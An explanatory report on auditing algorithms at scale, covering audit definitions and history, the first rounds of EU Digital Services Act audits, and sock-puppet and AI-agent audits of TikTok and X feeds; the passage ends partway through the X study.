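# Auditing algorithms at scale: automated testing, logging and outside access

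## What is an algorithm audit, and what does it mean to do one at scale?

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an automated system against a stated claim, rule or standard, and the auditor reports the result to someone who can act on it. The system might rank posts in a social media feed, screen job applicants or answer questions as a chatbot. The organisation whose system is audited is called the auditee. People who use the system, or whose applications it screens, usually see only their own result, which is weak evidence of how the system treats everyone else.

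One of the earliest cases involved SABRE, a computerised reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using it to book most airlines' flights. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, which was often an American Airlines flight even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Rival airlines compiled data on the pattern, as the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa recounts in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), and the US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated. American's president told Congress that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 1984 the Board required operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria determined the order of flights and how each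 was weighted.

### What an audit is not

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, warns that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit more narrowly, requiring a named target, stated expectations, an assessor independent of the engineers who built the system, and the aim of holding someone to account. Their review of the academic literature left out studies in which researchers tested hypothetical models they had trained themselves, because nobody outside the laboratory was answerable for those models.

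Testing by the team that built a system lacks the independence an audit requires, but Birhane and colleagues accept an audit by company employees who work separately from that team. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's checks on its own work "evaluation" or "assurance".

Certification is a judgment that a system meets a standard. An audit can supply the evidence for certification, but it can also report findings without deciding whether the system passes. Where no agreed standard exists, an audit can offer advice but not assurance, according to *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators.

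In an impact assessment, an organisation describes what a planned system could do to people and how it intends to limit the harm. The Canadian government's version is a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count such exercises as audits in a broad sense, along with the "conformity assessments" that the EU's AI Act requires before a high-risk system goes on sale. The narrower usage is probably better here, because an organisation can fill in a questionnaire without anyone observing what the system does.

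The last part of the definition, a recipient who can act, is the easiest to forget. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, treats measurement as one step in a longer process in which the auditee faces consequences or has to respond. Diakopoulos makes the more modest point that an audit produces information, which other people must then understand and use.

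### Who audits, and when

Organisations that build algorithms also audit them. One well-known framework for these internal audits, SMACTR, is named after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. It is designed for auditors who can talk to the engineers and read the design documents, which is the great advantage of working from inside. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders tend to discount the results because organisations run internal audits in different ways and rarely share the findings. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, adds the worry that people may be lenient when judging their own work.

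Some laws therefore require an independent auditor, typically a firm hired by the company being audited. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools before their first use and every year after.

Regulators also audit algorithms themselves. Australia's competition authority inspected the algorithms of the hotel-booking site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Academics, journalists and campaign groups audit algorithms without a contract or legal power. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos to see how the app would tailor its recommendations to each one.

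Researchers use conflicting terms for these groups. Birhane and colleagues call a hired firm an "internal" auditor because it has a contract with the auditee, but Cen and Alur call the same firm "external" and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the auditee does not hire. Asking who chose the auditor, who paid, and who decided what to publish is safer than relying on these labels.

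Independent auditors who work without a company's invitation can investigate any question, but they usually struggle to get the information needed to answer it. They may also face retaliation from the company afterwards, as Birhane and colleagues note. Metaxa contrasts this with a financial audit, where the company has to hand over its records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose the same arrangement for the most capable AI models, in which independent experts would verify developers' safety and security claims with deep, secure access to non-public information.

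An audit before release can test situations that are rare or too dangerous to wait for, while one after release can examine how the system affected real people. Post-release audits may follow an incident, recur on a schedule or run continuously. Outsiders can take part before release only if the developer invites them or a law gives them access. Brundage and colleagues would vary the timing by what is being audited, with periodic in-depth reviews of governance, fresh reviews when a new model appears, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

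### From paired applicants to sock puppets

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the audit method to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination in their own communities. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits. In such an audit, two people matched on everything the researchers can control except race ask about the same home, and the researchers compare how the landlord or agent treats them. But two people never match completely, and testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it.

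In a correspondence study, researchers send employers equivalent résumés from fictitious applicants and vary only a cue such as the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, roughly 5,000 in all, and found that employers called back applicants with Black-sounding names markedly less often. A few researchers can run such a study, but it captures less of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 audit studies of hiring, of which only 13 looked at job offers, while the rest stopped at earlier signs such as an invitation to interview.

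By 2013 researchers had applied the technique to software. Latanya Sweeney searched Google for people's names and examined the ads that appeared. Searches for Black-sounding names brought up ads hinting at an arrest record 25% more often than searches for white-sounding names did, according to course slides from Penn HCI.

A year later Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for auditing online platforms. They noted that the target of audits had changed as well as the tools. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an audit of a search engine examines one company, which may fight back.

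In a code audit, the researcher obtains the program and reads it. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would reveal much, because harmful behaviour often arises from code and data together and can't be found in any single line. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) partly supports their doubt. It examined the roughly 615,000 lines that X has published of its recommender, the software that fills users' timelines, and traced each decision back from the finished timeline to whatever produced it. At 13 points the tracing had to stop because the running code needs a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain.

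In the second design, a user survey, researchers ask people what a platform showed them, or ask them to share their searches and results, a method now called data donation. The experiences are real, but memories are unreliable, and without an experiment it is hard to tell what caused a difference between two groups.

A scraping audit replaces the users with a script that sends queries and saves the results. It works well for public information, but it too lacks random assignment. In a sock-puppet audit, software poses as users and the researchers choose each false account's traits, which makes the audit an experiment. This design most closely resembles the résumé study. However, it feeds false data into the platform and, in the United States in 2014, exposed researchers to legal risk under an anti-hacking law.

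Those legal risks led Sandvig and colleagues to a fifth design, the crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer humans carry out the same tasks as the scripts. They thought it the most promising of the five, but researchers have mostly used scraping instead. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of public platforms published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 87 scraped without imitating a particular user, 48 scraped while imitating one, and 32 used crowdsourcing. Only one was a code audit, and it examined open-source news apps.

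### Access and measurement

The tests an auditor can run depend on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard terms for the types of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

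The auditor also has to turn an expectation into something measurable. For decisions about people, a common measure is the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision. Suppose a lender's software approves 120 of 200 applicants in one group and 100 of 200 in the other. The shares are 0.60 and 0.50, so the gap is 0.10, or ten percentage points.

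Whether ten points is a failure depends on the standard. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice, flags a disparity when the lower share is less than 80% of the higher. Here 0.50 ÷ 0.60 is about 0.83, so the software would pass if the rule applied to lending. It would fail a standard that capped the gap at five points. The gap could also reflect differences in income or debt between the two groups, which an auditor who has only the approval counts cannot check.

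### Four ways to count scale

That calculation covers one property of one system, for two groups at one moment. An audit can cover more properties, systems, groups or points in time, and "auditing at scale" may refer to any of these.

The most visible measure of scale is the number of systems covered. A field can publish many audits and still leave most platforms unexamined. Of the 176 audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 67 examined Google Search, 31 YouTube, 5 TikTok and 2 Instagram.

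Auditing at scale also means covering successive versions of a system. X's 2025 update reached the public code as a single change that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195, and anyone who had audited the earlier code would have had to audit it again. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Scale can also mean the number of kinds of user or input an audit covers, and coverage here is limited. In the same review, 132 studies used English-language material and none focused on Hindi. Of the 38 that considered gender, 32 treated it as binary. Such gaps can hide large differences in performance. Metaxa's group asked chatbots thousands of questions about US abortion law and found average accuracy of about 78% across the 50 states, but accuracy was as high as 99% for Vermont and as low as 44% for North Dakota.

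The fourth count is the number of properties checked. The same chatbot may need tests for accuracy, for harmful advice and for unequal error rates between groups. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of facial analysis, tested for unequal error rates. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022) reports that errors in that audit reached 34% for women of colour, compared with 0.8% for white men. Auditors often check fewer properties to raise one of the other counts, or the reverse. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) contrasts conventional DSA audits, which cover everything from security to content policies but only at a single point in time, with behavioural testing, which can run continuously but covers only what the algorithm does.

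Suppose an auditor tests 10 platforms, each with a new version every month for a year, for 20 kinds of user and 5 properties. That is 10 × 12 × 20 × 5 = 12,000 separate questions. Because feeds and chatbots vary from one run to the next, suppose the auditor also repeats each session 30 times. One recorded session can be used to check all five properties, so the audit needs 10 × 12 × 20 × 30 = 72,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, they would take 12,000 hours, or around seven years of full-time work for one person, not including the time needed to judge the results.

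Two languages, five age bands and two income levels already produce 20 kinds of user. Adding a third language raises that to 30 and the number of sessions to 108,000. That is too many for a manual audit, in which people design each test, collect the evidence and judge it case by case. It requires an automated audit, in which software runs the tests, labels the results, or does both.

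## Why are manual audits slow, and what do they miss?

People could not audit 72,000 sessions by hand, but much smaller manual audits are slow too. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, examined whether Google's biggest services complied with the DSA between 1 June 2024 and 31 May 2025. It completed its reports on 27 August 2025, according to Google, and platforms published that year's audits in late November and early December. A fault that began in June 2024 could therefore have stayed hidden from the public for nearly eighteen months, even though EY had a legal right to Google's data.

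### Where the time goes

An audit starts with scoping, when the auditor decides what to check and what would count as a failure. The DSA lists platforms' duties but words many of them loosely. For example, platforms must decide on complaints without "undue delay" and suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content. Someone has to turn those words into numbers, and *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that auditors mostly left this to the platforms. EY's report on Facebook uses the legal text as its audit criteria, along with the company's own definitions where they exist. Facebook had set the time limit for complaints at 72 hours and the threshold for "frequently" at seven violations in a year. Using a company's thresholds saves the auditor a lot of legal work, but it means the company is audited against its own reading of the law.

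Next the auditor needs material from the company. The DSA obliges platforms to give their auditors all relevant data, so these auditors avoid much of the negotiation that others face, but they don't always get everything. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X told its first auditor, FTI Consulting, that it had assessed data-related risks separately, then failed to produce the document. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. Interviews take up staff time on both sides.

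Auditors can collect evidence faster when they can rely on the company's internal controls. If a platform has an automatic check that blocks every advertisement without a label, an auditor who has tested the check can infer that most ads carry labels without looking at many of them. If there is no such check, or it often fails, the auditor has to examine individual ads, which accountants call substantive testing. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that no platform had controls on its recommender mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

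Someone then has to label what the audit collected, for instance by deciding whether each video is harmful. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues planned 21 runs. In each run, two test accounts would each watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, for a total of 42,000 videos across all runs. At 30 seconds per video, one person would need 350 hours to label them, or about nine weeks of full-time work. The researchers compared hashtags and view counts instead. Labelling by hand would have been more precise but would have required a smaller study.

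Judging the evidence is also slow, because the EU's rules for DSA audits require it to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no threshold, so each firm has to decide case by case how much is enough. Reading the results takes time too. The firms wrote many hundreds of pages for the first round, and each platform publishes a version without confidential material, along with a report on what it will do about the findings. When the third round came out in late 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the documents as lengthy and often hard to understand, and introduced a library that lets AI assistants search them and cite the page.

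### What the first DSA audits checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* examines four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY wrote the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms, wrote the one on TikTok. Both firms worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial statements. It gives auditors five ways to gather evidence:

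- Inspection: examining records, policies, settings or samples of code.
- Observation: watching someone else carry out a procedure.
- Inquiry: asking people who should know, usually managers.
- Confirmation: getting evidence directly from a third party.
- Re-performance: carrying out a procedure independently to see whether it works as documented.

These methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. But a recommender keeps learning from new data, so a check on one afternoon is weak evidence of how it will behave the following month. Re-performance is the closest of these methods to a real test, but the auditors seem to have done little of it. To check that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY inspected "a submission" and confirmed that a receipt followed. Holznagel points out that EY does not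 say whether it tried different interfaces, inputs or kinds of user.

The four reports can be compared on three rules that concern algorithms directly.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform ranks their feed | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not verify the effect of the settings over the whole period |
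| No ads based on profiling for users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Reported that age classification was reasonably accurate, without figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, which the European Commission was investigating |
| No ads targeted with sensitive data such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could choose only from approved options | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible | Tested that the system blocked ads containing banned keywords |

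An auditor's definition of a term can leave a risk untested, as the rule on minors shows. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had stopped showing ads to users it identified as minors. The remaining risk was that children who had entered a false age would see ads, but EY left them out of the audit by accepting stated age as "reasonable certainty". For YouTube, EY gave no error rate and did not describe its test, so a reader cannot tell how often the company misclassifies children.

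None of the checks on sensitive data would detect a substitute for that data. An advertiser who cannot select "diabetes" may still reach much the same people through permitted interests or browsing behaviour, and auditors would have to look at who receives the ads to find out.

EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram are nearly identical in method and conclusion, although the two services have different users. KPMG tried to answer a harder question about TikTok, which was whether the feed settings worked throughout the audit period. It reported that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender, and therefore gave a negative conclusion. EY reached positive conclusions without answering the same question.

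Four reports by two firms are a small sample, and confidential annexes may contain figures missing from the public versions. The researchers also develop automated audits, which they recommend as a complement to traditional ones. But other readers of the first round reached similar conclusions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared the audits of recommender rules and concluded that, without clear standards, their effectiveness depends on which firm does the work and how it defines key terms. Holznagel found that EY, in its YouTube report, says it gives no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

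Manual audits also miss problems that a more willing auditor could have found with the same methods. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. Campaign groups had pointed out that Facebook and Instagram did not save a user's choice of that feed, which anyone with a phone could check in minutes, yet EY did not raise the problem. EY also skipped 14 provisions on Facebook because the Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had open investigations there. FTI, by contrast, reached conclusions about X on provisions under investigation. According to Albert, it was also the only first-round auditor to issue negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to public health or civic debate.

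### Did later rounds improve?

Judging by the audit opinions alone, compliance improved in the second round, which covered 23 services. By KPMG's count, the share of obligations that received a negative opinion fell from 11% to 6%. For the rules on recommender systems, between 13% and 25% of first-round opinions were negative, depending on the provision, and none were in the second round. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, so it was partly assessing its own profession's work.

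A falling share of negative opinions could mean that platforms improved or that auditors became more lenient. After FTI's critical report, X hired a different auditor, BDO, which withheld judgment wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG counts no negative opinions on individual obligations in BDO's report. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service. Part of that increase may come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every obligation in the article, so one failure could count several times.

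In the second round, auditors gave 43% of services a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported and how to appeal. They also found technical errors that had occasionally let ads reach users under 18. Records and samples can reveal failures like these. However, some reports still lacked an explanation of how the auditor had tested each obligation. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because so many investigations were open.

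The standard for checking children's ages changed in July 2025, when the Commission published guidelines under which a user's own declaration is no longer enough, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors could use them as a benchmark from the third round onwards. In the second round, auditors mainly told adult sites and marketplaces to improve their age checks. They reached no conclusion on several social media platforms, where age checks matter most, because of the investigations.

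### Findings that expire

Even a thorough audit may describe a system that has since changed. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tested how long such findings last by rerunning two earlier studies of TikTok's For You feed, by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and colleagues. Both studies had used software to run test accounts, so the problems described next also affect automated audits.

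The researchers created accounts in pairs. Both accounts in a pair watched videos at the same time and differed in one factor: where they appeared to be, how long they watched, what they liked or whom they followed. Any difference between the two feeds beyond the usual noise should come from that factor.

Much of the original setup no longer worked. The published code for one study lacked essential parts, such as the layout of its database, and the link to the other study's code was dead. Boeker and Urman's accounts had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok had changed the structure of its web pages, and changed it again several times during the rerun. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an ad, so the researchers had to adapt the software to handle them. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned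 accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there. The whole effort took about nine person-months over five months.

Several findings had also changed. In the earlier studies, following a creator shaped the feed most, but in 2025 watching had the strongest effect. The earlier studies had also found that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference, but in the rerun, accounts that watched a video four times over saw a marked increase in similar content. The share of videos that matched the accounts' interests, about 36%, remained within the 30–50% range that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported.

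Feeds had also become more varied. Two accounts that behaved identically now received feeds with an average similarity of 10%, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's study. Similarity here is the percentage of two videos' distinct hashtags that appear on both, so two videos with ten distinct hashtags between them, two of which they share, are 20% similar.

It is hard to say how much of this reflects a change in TikTok's algorithm. When the researchers requested their accounts' data under EU privacy law, the viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. If the recommender never received those signals, the audit would understate how much following an account affects recommendations.

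An auditor could also report either a huge or a moderate effect of location from the same recordings, depending on how similarity was measured. By the strict hashtag measure, the similarity between most foreign accounts' feeds and American feeds was only about a tenth of the similarity among American feeds. A looser measure, which counted any matching or overlapping hashtag, put the similarity to American feeds at around 65% for most foreign accounts and 80–90% for American ones.

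Bandy (2021) warned in *Problematic Machine Behavior* that frequent updates could quickly make audit findings outdated. Manual audits have this problem too, and repeating one means paying for most of the labour again. Automation makes repetition cheaper only if someone maintains the software and publishes enough detail for others to use it.

### What nobody audits

Audits also miss whatever nobody chooses to examine. Of the 62 audits in Bandy's review, 30 examined Google and only five examined YouTube. YouTube later received more attention. Of the 128 audits in *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), an earlier version of the review by Urman and colleagues, 22 examined YouTube. The paper suggests that American concern about right-wing radicalisation drove the increase. The only audited platforms from outside Western democracies were the Chinese search engine Baidu and the Russian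 search engine Yandex.

The choice of countries was just as narrow. The United States featured in 73 of the 128 audits, Germany in 23, and Britain and France in nine each. India appeared in four, always alongside at least three other countries, and Indonesia in two. Only one audit used Mandarin, which has about 1.1 billion speakers. The review found no audit of YouTube in an authoritarian country, although people in some of those countries use it as an alternative to state television.

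Audit results from one country may not hold in another, even if the platform runs the same software in both, because the software selects from different content. A search engine that returns reliable medical advice in English may have much less of it to choose from in another language.

Researchers tend to study what is close to them, and 70 of the 128 audits had at least one author at an American institution. Both reviews probably undercount work in languages other than English, since Bandy included only papers in English and the later review searched with English keywords. Still, most of the audits they counted already used software to collect data, so automation alone has not closed the gap in coverage. Someone still has to choose the country, write realistic queries and understand the results.

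Legal duties can direct attention to platforms that researchers neglect. The second round of DSA audits included Snapchat, Booking.com, the fashion retailer Zalando and several pornography sites. But the requirement applies only to services with a very large audience in the EU. Two of those due for a first audit, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no report by December 2025.

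### Expertise and judgment

An audit team may lack other kinds of knowledge besides language. Chiodo argues that the team should include a counterpart for each role among the developers, because auditors cannot assess work that none of them knows how to do. For a chatbot, that might mean one person who understands how the company gathered its training data, another who can examine the training itself and a third who knows the safety filters. Krywko reports that finding enough qualified people is already a problem.

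The argument is strongest for audits that examine how a company built a system. Tests of a system's results need less inside knowledge. Mosnar and colleagues, for example, did not need a TikTok engineer to show that longer viewing changes a feed. An audit team that copies the developers' roles may also share their blind spots, especially if nobody on either team knows much about the people the system affects.

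In the best-known example of such a blind spot, researchers in 2019 examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra support. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

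The software predicted spending well, so an audit that compared predicted with actual spending could have passed it. The researchers found the fault by considering what the score was for and comparing patients' scores with how ill they were. A program could repeat that comparison at every hospital, but only after someone had recognised that illness was the right thing to measure.

People can also notice omissions in a company's written reasoning, which test accounts cannot expose. X limits the reach of some borderline posts instead of removing them, and its risk assessment treated this policy only as a safeguard. FTI's auditors objected that leaving more of that material online could also create risk, which X had not assessed.

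A single observation is sometimes enough to prove that an algorithm failed. Bandy describes how one report that Google had tagged Black people as "gorillas" brought wide publicity and a quick response from the company. Another researcher, Noble, exposed serious problems in Google Search with one screenshot of the results for "black girls". But estimating how often such failures happen, and to whom, takes many more searches.

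## How can outsiders test a platform that shows every user something different?

Latanya Sweeney audited Google ads by searching for a list of names, and anyone could have repeated her searches. A personalised feed can't be tested from such a list, because what someone sees on TikTok or X depends on traits such as age and location, and on everything they have done there before. Much of that history consists of reactions to posts the platform selected, so each recommendation helps to shape the next. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that the inputs to such a system are whole histories, which are far too numerous to test one by one.

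Suppose a user responds to each post in one of four ways: liking it, following its author, opening the replies or ignoring it. After 20 posts there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of actions, before counting differences in the posts or the user. Outsiders also can't normally go back and try a different action from the same point, because the platform has already recorded the first one.

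Outsiders can study some feeds without test accounts. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) followed Reddit's r/popular this way for 11 months, because that trending feed is open to everyone. To audit a personalised feed, researchers have to either create test accounts or recruit real users.

### From a question to a set of accounts

A sock-puppet audit begins with a question narrow enough to test. *D3.1 Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026), from the Slovak research institute KInIT, gives the example of how the prevalence of persuasive false claims against vaccines in YouTube's search differs between age groups. The auditor turns the question into a scenario, which sets out the accounts to create, what each one does and for how long. Here, the auditor might give the accounts different declared ages and use the same searches for each. Software runs the accounts and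 records what the platform shows them. People or software then label the recordings, here by marking each video that makes a false claim, and the auditor compares the results between age groups.

The scenario for testing a feed usually has two phases. In the seeding phase, the account is given a history of interest in a topic, typically by searching for it and watching videos about it. In the second phase, the account browses the feed while the software records what appears.

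Seeding accounts with a political leaning can fail. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) first had accounts passively watch partisan election videos, which barely personalised their feeds. They then had 20 accounts search for well-known partisan channels and watch videos there. This worked for 17, judging by the politics of the videos TikTok then recommended. Without checking those recommendations, they would have counted the other three accounts as partisan even though their feeds gave little sign of it.

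Yan and Wu compared the comments that these 17 accounts and five untrained ones saw under politically neutral election videos. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw almost the same top comments, but the order differed greatly for a quarter of the videos. To separate personalisation from chance, they compared the differences between political groups with those within each group. This comparison is essential on TikTok because even accounts that behave identically receive different feeds.

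An account used in one test carries its history into the next, so *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once. It ran the accounts on machines inside the country, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, and recorded recommendations from the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The first DSA audits did little to check whether platforms obeyed the ban on profiling-based ads to minors. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok obeyed the ban.

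In December 2025, researchers created pairs of accounts that appeared to be in Germany. One account in each pair gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, but both had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The researchers kept the age gap small so that a difference between the feeds would more likely reflect legal status than generational tastes.

After a day of seeding, both accounts in a pair browsed at the same time for an hour a day over ten days. A language model checked each video's description and other text for a match with the account's interest. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

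A second model examined three frames from each video and sorted the videos into four categories:

- Formal ads, which an advertiser pays TikTok to show.
- Disclosed ads, which a creator or brand has labelled as a paid partnership or as promotion of its own products.
- Undisclosed ads, which promote something without such a label.
- Videos with no commercial purpose.

The categories matter because the DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote. If a cosmetics company pays a creator directly, the creator's post falls outside that definition, so the ban does not cover it.

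The researchers dropped the politics pair because neither the model nor human annotators could label its videos reliably. The other six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. The researchers measured profiling by taking the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For example, the minor interested in beauty saw 148 disclosed or undisclosed ads, of which 136 (91.9%) were about beauty. The other two minors saw 89 such ads, of which 5 (5.6%) were about beauty. The profiling effect was the difference, 86.3 percentage points.

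The effect was 83.7 points for minors interested in fitness and 93.2 points for those interested in gaming. The formal ads that adults saw had effects of only 10.4 to 16.4 points. Creators had labelled 14 of the 237 disclosed and undisclosed ads shown to minors.

The minors saw 28 formal ads in total, compared with 515 for the adults. Solarova and colleagues found no consistent profiling in the minors' ads and concluded that TikTok was complying with the ban, but 28 ads is a small sample for that conclusion. The minor interested in fitness saw no formal ads, and three of the seven shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming.

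The effect for creators' promotions is too large for labelling errors to explain, but it doesn't show that TikTok singled out promotions for targeting. An account that likes every beauty video will receive more beauty videos, many of which promote a product. A comparison with non-commercial videos would help to show whether promotions followed the accounts' interests more closely than the rest of the feed did. Either way, the ordinary recommender was delivering commercial content to minors according to their interests.

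### Drift, and a way to rewind

Running more accounts allows more comparisons. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested whether the feed would gradually push users towards divisive topics, or towards one side of them. They ran 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States, which together encountered more than 80,000 different videos.

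In one group of 32 accounts, eight were interested in each of four topics: US politics, vaccines, climate change and whether the Earth is flat. Within each topic, four accounts took each side. All 32 also watched any cooking videos that appeared. Over 15 days, the politics accounts encountered 5,117 videos on their topic, compared with 735 for the flat-earth accounts, 126 for the vaccine accounts and only six for the climate accounts. Cooking came to dominate every feed except the political ones. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics were used about equally often.

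In January 2026, another four accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics. TikTok showed them mostly left-leaning political videos, and the share rose slightly over time. An earlier audit, around the 2024 election, had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content. Pecher and colleagues suggest that news events may have influenced their result. Four accounts and nine days of browsing are too little evidence to conclude that the algorithm's political lean has changed.

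These audits can't show how an account's feed would have developed if it had been used differently. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) came close to showing this in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* by copying one account's viewing history to several new accounts on TikTok's mobile app. They first checked that the copies worked. Four copies of a cooking-focused account received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

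The researchers could then give different instructions to accounts with the same history. They used copies of an account that had watched cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "Not Interested". That last figure was about the same as for accounts with no history of watching cooking. The button works, but TikTok places it in a menu where many people may never find it.

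The effect of "Not Interested" may not last, and skipping has an even weaker effect. After 200 videos, some accounts that had been skipping a topic began watching it again. The researchers counted a relapse if an account that resumed watching then received significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept skipping. This happened in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Relapses were less common after "Not Interested" than after skipping.

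### AI agents on X

In these TikTok audits, software followed simple rules, such as watching everything on one topic and skipping the rest. Morosini and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University instead had a language model choose each action on X. They wanted more varied behaviour and a way to separate what a user does from who the platform thinks the user is.

The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, race and level of education drawn from US population data. Each persona had one of the political types that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, uses to describe Americans. Eight leaned left and six leaned right. For every post in the feed, the software sent GPT-4o the persona, the text, the author and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. The model returned one of four actions: like the post, follow the author, read the replies or ignore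 the post.

The researchers planned 80 accounts for each persona, divided at random into four groups of 20. In the baseline group, the accounts' public details matched the persona. In each of the other groups, the researchers changed one detail that X could observe or infer: the birth date, the apparent location, or the gender suggested by the display name. With 14 personas, that makes 1,120 accounts, the number given in the paper's summary. According to an appendix, the researchers deployed only 826, because the others failed verification during account creation.

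The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each was scheduled for eight sessions a day, lasting about ten minutes each. Half the sessions used the For You feed, where X's algorithm selects and ranks the posts, and half used the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The audit recorded more than 200,000 exposures, counting one each time a post appeared to an account.

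#### Changing the profile but not the behaviour

Older and younger people usually behave differently online, so if their feeds differ, an auditor can't easily tell whether the platform responded to their age or to what they clicked. The X study avoids this problem by changing the profile but not the persona. One persona was a man aged 30 to 49. In one group, his accounts gave X a birth date that made him at least 65, but GPT-4o still received the original description. The accounts in both groups therefore followed the same instructions when reacting to a post, so any difference between their feeds beyond chance had to come from X's response to the birth date.

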